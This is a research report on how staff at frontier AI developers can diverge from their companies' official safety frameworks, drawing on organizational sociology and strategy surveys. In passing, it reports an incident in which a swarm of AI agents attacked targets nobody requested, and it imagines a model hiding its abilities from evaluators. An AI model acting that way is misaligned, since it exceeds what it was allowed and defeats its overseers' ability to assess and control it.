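# Gaps between staff understanding and official safety strategy inside AI developers

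## Official safety strategy and four ways staff can diverge from it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the limit of what any existing system can do. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has published policies, blog posts and essays by its leaders about how it intends to keep its systems from causing severe harm. Together, these statements make up the company's official safety strategy. Employees have to carry out that strategy, but they may not have read it, may interpret it differently from the people who drafted it, may disagree with it, or may not see the company follow it.

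The central document is usually a frontier safety framework, a policy in which the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that would be dangerous if misused, tests its models against them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one.

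Such a framework does not explain why a company would build a product it fears, which is probably the first thing an outsider would ask. So an official strategy also includes a reason for building frontier AI and, at least in outline, some conditions for slowing down.

### What the three companies have published

Anthropic argues that careful developers should be at the frontier. Its chief executive restated the argument in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods, and match its practices because recruits and customers start asking for them. He concedes that the mechanism works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

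Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. It also lists recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, at the automated-research threshold, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough that even attackers backed by a top-tier state gain little, while its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on such security. An employee who has read only the recommendations will think Anthropic has promised much more than it has.

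Anthropic's conditions for slowing down also depend on its competitors. It commits to delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it delays until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information about competitors that both scenarios require. Outside these scenarios, it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to its judgment.

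That judgment has had some effect. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first big stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei calls such measures pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development. Employees of frontier developers have published an open letter on the same subject. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

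OpenAI's case for building artificial general intelligence starts from its mission, which is that the technology should benefit all of humanity. The company prefers iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, learning from how people use and misuse each one, and letting society adjust before the next arrives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes this idea in a promise to share what the company learns so that "society can make well-informed choices" about new risks. The framework covers three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical threats and cybersecurity.

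OpenAI's most specific statement on slowing down is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026. At the time, OpenAI had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had also just been through the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The statement reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until smaller ones gave more evidence of alignment. It mostly describes what OpenAI did, and little of it would oblige the company to do the same again.

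Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1, resembles the other two in form. The company justifies building AI mostly by its benefits. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), introducing the third version for the company, cited advances in mathematics, biology and astronomy, as well as personalized education. The clearest condition applies to release. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, no model is broadly deployed until an internal body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment. To check whether the company had followed its framework, an employee would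 need to know what evidence the reviewers saw, and most employees presumably don't.

### Four gaps and the evidence for each

A knowledge gap exists when staff do not know what is in the official strategy. Researchers can find one by asking questions that have right answers in the published text, such as whether Anthropic has promised to follow its own industry-wide recommendations. Asking people whether they are familiar with the policy is a much weaker test, because those who have only skimmed a summary are likely to say yes.

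In a meaning gap, staff and leaders both know the official strategy but use the same words, especially "safety", to mean different things. A product manager may call a model safe if it refuses to explain how to make a weapon, while an alignment researcher may mean that it would not deceive its developers. Asking for definitions doesn't reveal this gap well, because people repeat the official one. It works better to describe one incident to both groups and ask whether it counts as a safety failure.

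Anthropic (2026) noted in its changelog that a phrase in version 3.0, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, could mean doubling the pace at which capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the pace. By its arithmetic, if a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, effective scale grows ninefold, so two such years in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce nearly that much. OpenAI risks similar confusion because it keeps two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists for legal compliance, warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

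A belief gap opens when staff know the strategy but doubt that it is right or that it will work. Measuring this gap requires first checking that staff understand the strategy, because somebody who rejects a strategy they have misread mainly has a knowledge gap. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes from outside Anthropic, is a good example of an informed doubter. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Race to the Top at length and agrees that the recruiting effect is real, but rejects the strategy because Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate" and the company draws others into a race to superintelligence on the way there. An Anthropic employee could hold exactly that view. Finding out would take confidential answers to fairly specific questions, such as whether a particular safeguard will hold against a state attacker, since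 staff can easily express general confidence whatever they believe.

In the conduct gap, staff know the stated strategy but see the company act differently. When their perception is accurate, organizational theorists call this policy–practice decoupling. Establishing decoupling requires the text of the commitment in force at the time and a record of what the company did. Testimony alone shows that someone perceived a breach, and that person may have been remembering an older rule or have seen only part of the decision. Soft wording makes decoupling even harder to establish. Anthropic, for example, describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", so it can miss one without breaking a promise.

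### One pause rule, four employees

OpenAI's August post contains a commitment specific enough to use as an example. An automated system monitors training runs and evaluations in which the company's more capable models use tools. When it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The four employees in the following examples are fictional.

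The first employee joined a research team in October and has never read the post. When the page arrives, she assumes that security will deal with it and goes back to work. She has a knowledge gap that a one-line quiz would have revealed.

The second can recite the rule. He looks at the alert, decides that it is probably false and lets the run continue, because he takes "conclusively" to mean that an experienced engineer is satisfied. His managers meant that somebody has shown the alarm to be false. He would pass the quiz, but the meaning gap would show if he were asked whether to pause when he thinks the odds are four in five that the alarm is false.

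The third, a safety researcher, reads the rule as her managers do and would pause exactly when it requires, but she thinks it will fail when it matters. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If that half hour and the rule's own half hour both run out, an hour passes before anyone stops anything, and a model that is very good at cyberattacks can do a lot in that time. She may be wrong, since the most serious alerts could go out much faster than the target, but her disagreement is a belief gap either way.

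The fourth staff member knows the rule, shares the official interpretation of it, and thinks it is a good rule. But one night when he is on call, the half hour ends without a verdict and the run continues because a manager wants to save its progress first. This is a conduct gap, and the proof is in the paging log and the run's timestamps.

A survey on whether these four employees support OpenAI's approach to monitoring would identify the third and quite possibly miss the rest. One gap can also hide another. If the first employee had been on call that night, she would have watched the run go past the half hour and noticed nothing wrong. When few employees know the rules, violations can go unreported, and the company's internal reports can make it look as if nobody breaks them.

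### Who counts as staff

All four of those employees work close to the models, but most people at a large developer do not, and they encounter the strategy in other ways. Safety researchers run many of the tests behind it, so they are the most likely to know it well, and perhaps to doubt it because they know where it is weak. The people who train models encounter it as a constraint. After the August changes at OpenAI, many of their computing jobs could not resume until they had been moved to more isolated environments. Product teams encounter it at launch. Salespeople may hardly see it except in contracts. At Anthropic, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer reviews the major ones.

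Unlike other staff, executives propose the strategy and can revise it. A company would treat an engineer's deviation from the written strategy as a problem, but it may change the strategy to fit the chief executive's plans. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them.

Staff also differ in what information they can access. Anthropic shares its safety roadmap with every full-time employee but guarantees the full text of its risk reports only to a group of at least 200, so some employees could not fill gaps in their knowledge by reading more.

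For these reasons, a single percentage for "staff" can be misleading. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 other employees, and 90% of the researchers and 30% of the others could state the 30-minute rule. The overall figure would be 36%. That may not be alarming, because what matters for this rule is whether the people who get the page know it.

### A strategy that keeps changing

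The date of the question matters as much as who answers it, because official policy changes. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced that promise with the present division between its own plans and its recommendations to the industry. It cited a collective action problem: if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

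Someone who joined Anthropic in 2025 and learned the policy then could now be sincerely wrong about its most important provision. They could also mistake an ordinary decision under the new policy for a broken promise. A colleague who followed the rewrite closely might have developed a belief gap because they trusted the old strategy but not the new one. OpenAI's staff have been through a similar change. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once said it would not release any model above "medium risk", and that it changed this policy in April 2025.

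Smaller revisions are more frequent. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and three of the last four changed how it defines a capability threshold. OpenAI announced in August that its Preparedness Framework would change, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a separate policy on the speed of development.

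A developer sometimes gives two official answers to the same question about its strategy within a week. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day later the company told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published a few days earlier, had already called it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold in July. Anyone surveying Anthropic's employees on whether the company has reached its own threshold would first have to decide which answer to count as correct.

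## Theory: how organizations pass a mission to their staff

Sociologists and political scientists have studied gaps between what leaders decide and what employees do since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in government agencies, schools and large companies. Some describe leaders who want staff to follow a policy and have to overcome distance, habit and local pressure. Others describe organizations that do quite well with a policy their staff ignore, so nobody tries very hard to close the gap. An AI developer could fit either description, and may well fit both in different departments.

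### Keeping forest rangers to one policy

In *The Forest Ranger*, first published in 1960, Kaufman (2006) asked how the US Forest Service got its rangers to carry out one national policy when they ran districts far from Washington and from one another. Kaufman, a political scientist, studied five of these districts, according to *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about the book. The Service was remarkably uniform, despite several forces he listed that might have pulled it apart. Internal communication was difficult, rangers had their own preferences, and a ranger could come to side with the ranchers or timber companies he lived among.

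Part of the explanation is that superiors made many decisions in advance, which Kaufman calls "preformed" decisions. They anticipated the situations a ranger might meet, sorted them into categories and wrote down the steps for each, so the ranger only had to work out which category applied. A frontier safety framework works in much the same way, with levels of capability as its categories. But Kaufman says superiors can preform decisions only once experience has shown them which kinds of situation are likely. The Forest Service had about fifty years of experience by then, whereas AI developers are writing rules for models that nobody has built yet.

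The Service also checked up on its rangers. They filed reports and kept official diaries, inspectors visited them, and the public could appeal their decisions. Frequent transfers kept rangers from growing too attached to one place.

Finally, the Service tried to reduce the need for checking. It selected recruits who fitted in, trained them after they joined and encouraged them to identify with the organization, until most of them conformed voluntarily. The Service's methods cover most of the gaps an AI developer could have. Written rules and training reduce the knowledge gap, selection and identification reduce the belief gap, and inspection reveals the conduct gap. None of these methods improves the policy itself. In *Let's Look Again*, a later reply to a critic, Kaufman (2017) wrote that he had never set out to evaluate the Service's policies, only to describe how they turned into action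 in the field.

Even in the Forest Service, conformity had limits. O'Leary's *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (2009) tells the story of Claude Ferguson, who joined the Service in 1940 and rose to supervise the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana. In 1974 his successor had trails for off-road vehicles built there. The Service's manual required the regional forester to approve any steep trail before work began, but crews finished several without that approval. Ferguson also said the money came from a budget for routine maintenance. He wrote a sworn statement for a conservation group that was suing the Service, and a federal court ordered a halt. Ferguson had absorbed what the Service taught about protecting forests, and he judged his successor, who was now his superior, by it. He used the manual, which superiors had written to control people in the field, to help show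 that this superior had broken the rules.

Ferguson was unusual in going to court, but many of his colleagues saw a difference between the values the Service professed and those it rewarded. Kennedy, Haynes and Zhou (2005), in *Line Officers' Views on Stated USDA Forest Service Values*, surveyed 229 of the agency's line officers, the managers from district rangers up to the Chief. They gave the officers twenty values from the agency's publications and asked which six the Service rewarded most, which six it rewarded least and which six it should reward. Caring for ecosystems was one of the six that 76% of the officers said the Service should reward, while 22% put it among the least rewarded. For concern for future generations, 59% put it among the least rewarded. The officers saw teamwork, agency loyalty and meeting targets as the surest ways to get ahead.

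The distance had shrunk since a similar survey in 1989, when officers thought the Service valued timber at 9.1 on a ten-point scale. By 2004 they put the figure at 7.2, compared with 6.1 for their own view. Only managers took part, and 37% of those invited did not respond, so the results may not hold for the whole agency. But an AI developer could easily copy the method by asking staff which of the company's stated values it rewards. Their answers would reveal a perceived conduct gap without requiring anyone to accuse a manager.

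### Losing sight of the purpose

Kaufman's rangers followed rules that mostly suited their work. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, describes what can happen when the rules stop fitting. A bureaucracy needs reliable behavior, so it encourages strict devotion to its regulations. Officials gradually come to treat the regulations as absolute and forget that they serve a purpose. When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, the officials cannot adapt. Devotion that generally helps the organization work efficiently then gets in the way. Merton calls this the displacement of goals.

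His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

Something similar could happen with a safety framework. Suppose the framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, and a tester notices that a new model is extremely good at manipulating voters. If the tester calls the model safe because it is below every threshold, passing the tests has replaced the original goal. Leaders may still use "safe" to mean that a model is unlikely to do severe harm. They and the tester would then have a meaning gap, even though both could recite the framework.

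Merton traces devotion to rules partly to career incentives. Pensions, steady raises and promotion by seniority reward conformity, and officials adapt their thoughts, feelings and actions to the career they expect. This part of the theory applies less well to AI developers, where pay often includes shares, which gain value when the company does, whether or not the employee has followed the rules. Staff there who lose sight of the safety goal are probably more likely to focus on meeting launch dates than on following rules for their own sake.

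People can also depart from a policy without realizing it. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön studied this in *Theory in Practice* (1974), which is quoted at length in Gall's *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice* (2001). They assume that deliberate behavior follows a theory of action of the form "in situation S, if you want consequence C, do A". A person's espoused theory is the one they give when asked how they would act, while their theory-in-use is the one that governs what they do. The two may be incompatible, and the person may not know it.

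Under OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule, an engineer's espoused theory might be "if in doubt, pause". If she has let four doubtful alarms go by without pausing, each just before a deadline, her theory-in-use is closer to "if in doubt, pause, unless we're busy". She may be sincere when she tells an interviewer the first version. Argyris and Schön compare discovering a theory-in-use to working out a language's grammar from people's speech, so identifying one takes a record of many decisions.

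Argyris and Schön also distinguish two ways to learn from such a record. In single-loop learning, people change their actions but keep their underlying aims, as when a team retunes a detector that raises too many false alarms. In double-loop learning, they reconsider the aims themselves, such as how much delay they will accept for the sake of safety. The professionals they studied tended to think that testing their assumptions in public was intolerably risky. Such people could retune a detector for years without discovering that they disagree about its purpose.

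### Policies adopted for outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why an organization might adopt rules that nobody takes very seriously, a different problem from the excessive rule-following that makes Merton's officials fail. Organizations face pressure from public opinion, the law and important supporters to have the departments, programs and policies expected of a respectable organization. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work.

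These policies often fit the work badly because they are general, while the work keeps producing special cases, and because different outsiders may demand incompatible things. If managers enforced every policy and inspected the results, they would mainly produce a public record of inconsistency. So the organization keeps the formal structure but lets daily work depart from it. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely at what they do. Goals stay vague, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Staff sort out practical problems among themselves, sometimes against the rules. This arrangement lasts because people assume that everybody else is doing their job properly and tactfully overlook signs that they aren't, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. They insist that this confidence is not fraudulent. Committed employees often work hard behind the scenes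 to make things turn out well.

Meyer and Rowan expect this pattern where outsiders struggle to judge the output, citing schools and research and development units as examples. Frontier AI developers fit this description only partly. Customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but nobody can directly observe how much a safeguard has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. If the theory is right, policy and practice should differ more in safety than in product engineering.

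The theory also implies that organizations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but much more varied practices. METR's list of common elements in frontier safety frameworks fits that prediction, but it fits Amodei's Race to the Top equally well, since he expects developers to copy one another's good methods. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing what testers do day to day at several companies. Even then, the causes might differ from company to company. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) found that firms under identical pressures decoupled for different reasons.

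Meyer and Rowan described policy–practice decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that means–ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a policy that does not achieve its purpose, has become more common and more consequential. Outsiders now demand more transparency, which makes it harder for organizations to ignore their own policies, so they carry out even those whose connection to the goal is obscure. A review, *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), describes how the UK police service adopted part-time working but gained only slightly more part-time posts, and how the partners in a research consortium invested heavily in a joint project but missed its goal.

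According to Bromley and Powell, an organization in this position builds increasingly complex internal structures, constantly reforms itself and often diverts resources from its core goals. Anthropic's policy shows some of these signs: it has been revised many times, and it has a dedicated officer and risk reports. This is weak evidence, because a new policy for a fast-changing technology would need many revisions even if it worked.

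The two forms of decoupling feel different to employees. An evaluator who sees a colleague skip a required test perceives a conduct gap. Another evaluator may have a belief gap with no violation to point to, because she runs every test as the framework requires but doubts that any of them would catch a model that hides its abilities.

### Displaying a belief

Kunda (2006; first published 1992), in *Engineering Culture*, studied the engineering division of a large American technology corporation, which he calls Tech. This workplace was much more like an AI developer than the Forest Service was. Tech had grown from a few hundred employees to tens of thousands, according to Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, and its managers set out to teach newcomers the beliefs they credited for its success. They used carefully staged speeches by leaders, internal publications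 and trained experts in the company's culture.

In *Engineering Culture*, Kunda uses the term "normative control" for managers' attempts to shape what employees think and feel as well as what they do. He reports that admirers of the company he studied thought its culture led employees to both high performance and personal fulfillment, while critics saw a tyrannical attempt to get inside people's heads. The engineers he describes don't fit either account very well. In a comment the publisher prints with the book, the sociologist W. Richard Scott observes that the pressure affected employees even though they often knew managers were manipulating them and kept a mental distance from the official ideology.

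An outsider watching either a meeting at Tech or Kaufman's rangers might therefore have seen people who spoke and acted as their leaders wished. Most of the rangers apparently meant it, but many of the engineers had reservations that they did not necessarily voice. It would be just as hard to tell from a staff meeting at an AI developer, or from a survey with names attached, whether employees believed what they said.

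### Five predictions for AI developers

None of these authors was writing about AI developers, and most studied organizations that changed more slowly. Their theories still have testable implications for AI developers.

Rapid hiring should widen the knowledge gap. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of its employees have been there for less than a year. Kaufman's methods need time to work. Claude Ferguson, for example, had joined the Forest Service 34 years before he helped take it to court. Tech's managers responded to growth by teaching beliefs. So recent hires at an AI developer should explain the company's mission about as well as their colleagues, but score clearly worse on what its safety framework requires. If they match their colleagues on both, the company trains people faster than the theory predicts.

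Frequent policy revision should cause a different knowledge gap, this time among the longest-serving staff, whose wrong answers should match older versions of the policy. Together with the effect of hiring, this means that Anthropic's highest scores should come from people who joined around the February 2026 rewrite. The newest employees and those who learned the 2023 policy should do worse. Revision should also create a meaning gap, since teams have had little time to agree on what new wording covers. Teams judging the same borderline incident should disagree more about a recently rewritten threshold than about an old one.

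Hiring for belief in the mission should keep the belief gap small, at least until leaders change the strategy. After that, the gap depends largely on what employees identify with. Kaufman's typical ranger was loyal to the organization and would probably have gone along with a new strategy, whereas Ferguson was loyal to the purpose he thought the organization served. People who join an AI developer because they worry about AI seem more likely to resemble Ferguson, so the strongest doubts after a major change should come from those who cared most about the mission when they joined. A company could test this by asking employees the same questions at hiring and after the change. The prediction fails if the least committed recruits become the harshest critics.

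Equity pay should make a belief gap harder to detect. An employee with most of their wealth in company shares has a reason to support the strategy, or at least to appear to. Employees with more unsold shares should therefore express more support under their own names. If their support stays high when they answer anonymously, the incentive may have changed what they think, as Merton's account suggests. If it drops, they are behaving more like Kunda's engineers. Asking the same people before and after they sell shares would help, because those who already believe in the company may keep more of them.

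Secrecy between teams should distort how staff see the conduct gap. People notice shortcuts in their own team, but Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence implies that they assume teams they can't observe are following the rules. So a survey should find employees reporting more departures from the framework in their own team than they suspect elsewhere. This result would be fairly good evidence for the theory, because people usually think better of their own group than of others. The opposite result would suggest that secrecy makes people suspicious, perhaps because they hear only part of a decision and imagine the rest.

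### The case for loose coupling

A gap can also be useful, although all of these predictions treat it as a problem. For example, a general rule may be wrong for a particular case. Theorists call an organization loosely coupled when its formal rules only weakly affect what its members do. Meyer and Rowan point out that loose coupling lets people respond to practical circumstances, avoids disputes and helps an organization keep the support of outsiders who want different things.

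The Forest Service's later history supports the objection. In his original study, Kaufman warned of "the hazards of managerial success", fearing that the Service had achieved so much compliance and consensus that it would struggle to adapt. He later concluded that he had been right. The environmental, civil rights and women's movements all challenged the Service in the following decades. Iverson, an economist at the Service for 29 years, quotes in *Kaufman's Paradox* (2017) a harsher verdict that Kaufman gave in the 1990s: the better the agency became at manipulating minds, "the more uncertain its future became". An AI developer whose employees all shared the official view of safety might likewise overlook a danger that the official view leaves out.

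But Kaufman worried that the rangers thought alike, and staff can all follow a pause rule while disagreeing about the strategy. Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan describe it, is also a poor way to find better rules, because it works partly by reducing inspection. Some departures from a policy may be improvements, but nobody collects the evidence that would show which. A school can tolerate this because a teacher who wrongly ignores the curriculum does limited damage and can do better next year. A developer may not be able to correct a mistake with a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Governments and customers also rely on the commitments in a developer's framework, and they can't account for departures they never hear about.

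The objection is strongest where the rules are new, because developers lack the experience that Kaufman thought necessary for deciding in advance. Staff will sometimes need to depart from such rules. Ferguson's dissent was useful largely because he put it on record, so a court could examine his evidence. A developer could let any engineer pause a training run that the rules would allow to continue. It could also require anyone who continues a run past a required pause to give a written reason that people outside the team can read.

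## Measurements of strategy knowledge in other organizations

The easiest way to find out whether people know a strategy is to ask them to write it down. Donald Sull, who teaches strategy at MIT's business school, has spent years doing this with managers at ordinary companies. His results come closest to measuring the gap between what staff understand and the official strategy, although the strategies he asked about were mostly about markets and products.

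### Asking leaders to list the priorities

*No One Knows Your Strategy*, a 2018 MIT Sloan Management Review article by Sull and two coauthors, describes an American technology company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call Generex. In its annual employee survey, 97% of senior leaders said they clearly understood the company's priorities and how their own work contributed. The company had kept the same five priorities for two years, and the chief executive talked about them regularly. When Sull's team asked the same leaders to list the priorities, only a quarter could list three of the five, and a third could not list any.

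Only 3% of the leaders did not claim to understand the priorities, so at least 30% must have claimed to understand them but failed to name any.

The chief executive and the head of human resources had picked these 132 leaders, about 1.2% of the workforce, as the people they considered most critical to carrying out the strategy. Eleven belonged to the top team. Six of the eleven could list at least four of the priorities, but three could list only one, and two got none right in five tries. Top executives also listed eight priorities that were not official.

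Respondents answered in their own words, and a machine-learning algorithm and human coders sorted the answers into categories and compared them with the official list. Each person could list up to five priorities and passed by getting any three right, even if their company had five official priorities. This rule gives higher scores than requiring the full list. The coders may have missed some loose paraphrases, but they would have had to miss a great many to give a third of the leaders a score of zero by mistake.

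Generex was fairly typical. Across 124 organizations, 28% of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could list three priorities. The article does not give the number of respondents behind that figure. The sharpest drop was just below the top team. In the typical company, 51% of the top team could list the priorities, compared with 22% of the executives who reported directly to them, and the decline below that level was gentler. The article attributes the drop to the fact that direct reports are absent from top-level discussions and see the company from inside their own department.

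The scoring may explain part of that drop. According to a note in *Turning Strategy Into Results*, a companion article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Sull's team measured agreement among top executives by taking their five most common answers and counting how many executives had listed at least three of them. This method does not use an official list, so executives who all misremembered the strategy in the same way would get a perfect score. If the researchers also marked the direct reports against those five answers, the top executives had an advantage because the answers came from them. The result for Generex is more convincing because the company had an official list to check against.

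### One survey, reported many times

Several business publications have reported similar numbers, but most come from one survey, which Sull designed with Rebecca Homkes of London Business School, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem. According to London Business School's *Why senior managers can't name their firms' top priorities*, 11,000 senior managers at more than 400 companies took part, and only a third could list their firm's top three priorities. Those who had helped set the objectives did better, but Fortune (2015) reported that only about half of them could identify the objectives.

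*Why Strategy Execution Unravels*, by Sull, Homkes and Sull in Harvard Business Review, reported earlier data on nearly 8,000 managers at more than 250 companies. It found that 55% of middle managers could name at least one of their company's top five priorities. Low (2015), in *Strategy Execution Is a Key Performance Indicator*, reprinted much of the article. Chief Executive, a business magazine, gives 56% for a similar group at more than 500 companies, apparently from a later stage of the same project. Because the two figures largely describe the same data, their agreement doesn't show whether a different team with its own coding scheme would find the same thing.

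The sample is also not random, since some respondents were taking a London Business School course on carrying out strategy. The scores could be too low if their companies were struggling to carry out theirs, or too high if the respondents themselves were unusually interested in the subject.

Sull also has a commercial interest in the findings. *Biography*, a page on his website, describes him as the founder and managing partner of Charles Thames, a firm that helps organizations carry out their strategies. Charles Sull, a coauthor of the Harvard Business Review article, is a cofounder and partner. A company that learns its leaders can't name its priorities is a likely client. This interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the results, because the authors published their scoring rules and chose a lenient one.

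### Why people say they understand

The gap between 97% and a quarter is too large to be explained by a few managers exaggerating what they know. Some of it comes from the questions. Agreeing that the priorities are clear is easy, and "yes" is the polite answer when an employer asks. Listing the priorities from memory is hard, even for someone who would recognize each one immediately and takes them into account at work. Self-report therefore overstates what people know, while unaided recall probably understates it. A multiple-choice test that included plausible false priorities would help show by how much.

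People may also mistake hearing a message often for knowing it. In an example from the article that Low reprinted, the chief executive of a London professional services firm recited its strategy and priorities at the start of every monthly management meeting. In the firm's own survey, 84% of all staff agreed that they were clear on its top priorities, but fewer than a third of her management team could name two. This comparison is less direct than the one at Generex because the two figures describe different groups, although the management team had heard the priorities every month. In the wider survey, nearly 90% of middle managers thought their leaders communicated the strategy often enough.

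Those leaders often send confusing messages. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a large European bank whose executives agreed on four strategic priorities and then added them to the bank's existing demands on staff, which included 120 performance indicators, 20 promises to stakeholders, nine corporate values and eight conduct rules. Employees ignored the new priorities. In a recall test, an employee might well list a corporate value instead of a priority, and coders would mark that wrong even though the employee knew quite a lot about what the bank says it wants. When Sull's team asked what made strategy hard to understand, middle managers were four times as likely to blame the number of priorities and initiatives as to blame unclear communication. Nearly a quarter complained that top executives kept changing the message.

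More announcements would probably not fix this. Of the 69 items in the survey, the best predictor of whether managers knew the priorities was how consistently bosses explained why their team's goals mattered to the team and the company. Only half of the executives just below the top team said their boss did so. The survey shows only a correlation, and bosses at well-run companies may do many other things better too.

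The survey also contains some evidence of a belief gap. According to Chief Executive, half of the managers and experts on whom execution depends said they could easily explain the strategy. Another 17% said they mostly understood it but questioned whether it was the right way forward. Some of this second group may have misunderstood the strategy, since employees' claims to understand it proved unreliable at Generex.

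In the survey that Low reprinted, 84% of managers said they could rely on their boss and their direct reports all or most of the time, but only 9% said they could rely on colleagues in other units all the time, and about half said most of the time. This contradicts Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence, which implies that people assume other teams are doing their jobs properly. The test is imperfect because the question was about keeping promises to colleagues, not following policy. Still, the result suggests that employees of an AI developer may suspect other teams of cutting corners more readily than the theory implies.

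### Deliberate and accidental decoupling

A manager could pass Sull's test even if the company does not act on its priorities. Crilly and colleagues studied whether 17 multinationals carried out their published policies on corporate social responsibility, which covers what a firm does for society and the environment beyond its legal duties. They matched the firms in pairs and threes by industry and size, so that each group included one firm that carried out its policy consistently and at least one that did not. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union representatives.

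The 17 firms had made similar formal commitments. All had published ethical codes, and 16 had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise responsible practices but monitor their own compliance. The firm that had not joined was among the best at carrying out its policies.

Three of the firms seem to have deliberately decoupled policy from practice. Outsiders could not easily see what these firms did, and the firms' managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. The unit responsible for it sat in communications or corporate relations. One executive said, "We have received reputation awards but need to change our internal behavior." The compliance executive at a mining company wanted colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously, but the management team regarded that as a cost.

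In three other firms, two in high technology and one in chemicals, the researchers found little sign that anyone had intended local practice to drift away from the policy. Outsiders wanted different things from these firms, managers disagreed about what their firm owed society, and headquarters left a lot to regions and business units. An environmental campaigner who had visited one firm's factories in China said that even headquarters didn't have enough information about conditions there.

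The method Crilly and colleagues used to measure disagreement among managers would also work for a meaning gap, such as differing definitions of "safe" at an AI developer. They asked executives what their firm's responsibility was and scored each answer 1 if it stressed shareholders and the law, 2 if it stressed the people the firm affects, and 3 if it stressed solving society's problems. They then calculated the variance within each firm, which is 0 if all answers get the same score and 1 if half score 1 and half score 3. They counted a firm's executives as agreeing when the variance was below 0.3 and as disagreeing when it was above 0.6.

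Agreement among managers usually went with carrying out the policy, but not always. Managers at one extractive company agreed but did very little. A food company and a drug company carried out their policies fully although their managers disagreed. Executives at the food company saw social responsibility as a business opportunity, for example because it helped them attract good staff. A meaning gap therefore doesn't have to produce a conduct gap if people have another reason to do the work. The sample is small, and the two routes to decoupling account for only a little more than half of the decoupling in it.

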